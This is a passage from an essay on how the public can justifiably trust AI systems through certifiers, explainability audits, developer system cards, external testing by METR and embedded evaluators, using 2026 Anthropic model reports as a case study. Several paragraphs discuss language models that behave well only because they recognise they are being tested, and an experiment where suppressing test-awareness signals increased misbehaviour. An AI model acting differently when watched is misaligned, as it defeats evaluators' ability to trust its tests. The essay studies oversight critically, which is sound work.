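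Schmidt and Blatt think that the whole process must be reliable and that a responsible user must also have reasons to believe it is. Few users can collect these reasons themselves, so society has to divide the work and set up certifiers, institutions that assess people and machines together against recognised standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in particular uses, and what they have done about those problems.

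A construction model is a limited kind of explanation. A certifier would learn from the cancer detector's construction model that all the training scans came from one hospital, but not that the network had learned to respond to that hospital's stamp. The certifier would still have to test for that, but knowing where the scans came from would be a good reason to do so.

Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies will mostly be justified in trusting certifiers, because critics are free to expose misconduct. This is plausible for an institution with a long public record, but a new AI certifier doesn't have one, so the oncologist should ask how many systems it has refused to certify. A certifier that approves everything provides no evidence that a system works properly, just as a method provides no evidence that a classifier is good if it outputs "tissue" equally often for good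 and bad ones.

### Explainability audits

In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that auditors also check whether a system meets standards for explainability in the settings where people use it. These audits could then lead to certificates. They want the auditors to combine technical, psychological, ethical and legal perspectives.

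In an audit of the cancer detector, engineers could plant faults in similar networks and count how many the explanation method reveals. Psychologists could give a sample of oncologists altered scans and test whether the explanation improves their predictions. Lawyers and ethicists could check whether patients receive the explanations they are entitled to. Oncologists then wouldn't have to do any of this themselves, and an auditor who examines many detectors will know far better than any one oncologist could which explanation methods tend to fail.

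But a detector can be certified as explainable without working properly. A detector that relies on the stamp could pass the audit if its explanation made that reliance clear. In Kästner and colleagues' argument, the audit supports the first step, that the explanation is accurate and gives people like her enough understanding. To judge whether the detector works, she would still have to read the explanation or ask the auditors a different question. If the certificate reassures her about the detector's performance before she does either, the audit has made things worse.

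### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

For the most advanced AI models, the public depends on testimony much more than the oncologist does. An example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model released on 22 September. A system card is a developer's own report on what a model can do and what risks it poses. In the card's summary, Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The summary doesn't give the reasoning, for which Anthropic refers readers to an earlier document.

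That document, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), breaks the argument into eight main claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its assessment of their alignment. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can support "very unlikely" if they are fairly independent, like the two engineers who examined the detector separately, but they support much less if one mistake could undermine several of them. One such mistake could be underestimating how often models recognise tests, a possibility Anthropic lists among its limitations.

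Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores to date on an automated behavioural audit, which puts it through thousands of simulated scenarios. Like a trial of the cancer detector, the audit provides evidence that people can collect without understanding the model. But unlike the detector, a language model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models, which is a major reason to examine how a model works internally.

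Anthropic's system card for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, illustrates what looking inside a model can add. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved more in some tests. A reader can follow this explanation, and it bears directly on how far good behaviour in tests will carry over to ordinary use. But nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment without the model's internal values, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The public therefore has to take Anthropic's word for any similar finding about Opus 5.5, however clearly the company explains it.

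METR (2026), an outside organization, tested Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access through the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. It used five tasks to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its conclusions about AI research, then gives the verdict on misalignment in the next sentence, so a hurried reader could easily think the testing supported both. METR states that its summary doesn't attempt to assess the model's alignment. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

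Goldman's other kinds of evidence are mixed. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in a favourable verdict, but it also publishes unflattering results. For example, in tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in practice, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Anthropic has also changed its verdict for the worse. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from a related model, Fable 5, as very low. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. This is good evidence that Anthropic revises its verdict in response to bad news. It also suggests that the earlier verdict was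 too confident, and Anthropic corrected it because of the models' behaviour.

Someone who reads these documents carefully is justified in believing that Anthropic has looked for misalignment in several ways and considers the risk low. They also have some reason to believe that the risk is in fact low, but a considerably weaker one than Anthropic has, because they can't check most of the evidence.

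### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. The value of these evaluators will depend on what they are allowed to examine and publish.

Experts could see the test results that a company leaves out. Suppose a company runs five independent tests and publishes only one result, a pass. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each test, and a safe model has a 90% chance. The dangerous model then has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of passing at least one test, and the safe model is almost certain to. If the model was 70% likely to be safe beforehand, a reader who knows how the company chose the result should raise that only to about 78%. An expert who saw all five results would learn much more, because a safe model passes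 at least four of the tests 92% of the time and a dangerous one does so less than 1% of the time.

Embedded evaluators with enough access could also repeat experiments on a model's internal signals, or run ones that the company hadn't thought of. They would then be in something like the engineer's position, and the public could rely on people who don't sell the model. They could report honestly how much of the company's confidence comes from understanding the model and how much from watching it behave, though they couldn't provide an understanding that nobody has.

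Experts who spend months working inside a company may come to share its staff's assumptions, which makes their agreement less independent. If the company can end their access whenever it likes, they also have a reason to soften their criticism. It therefore matters who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company would rather keep private.

Such experts would have one clear advantage over a ten-day test, because they could follow the changes from one model to the next. On 11 November, seven weeks after the release of Opus 5.5, Mowshowitz (2026) was already discussing the system card for another Anthropic model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card included a new METR report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2.
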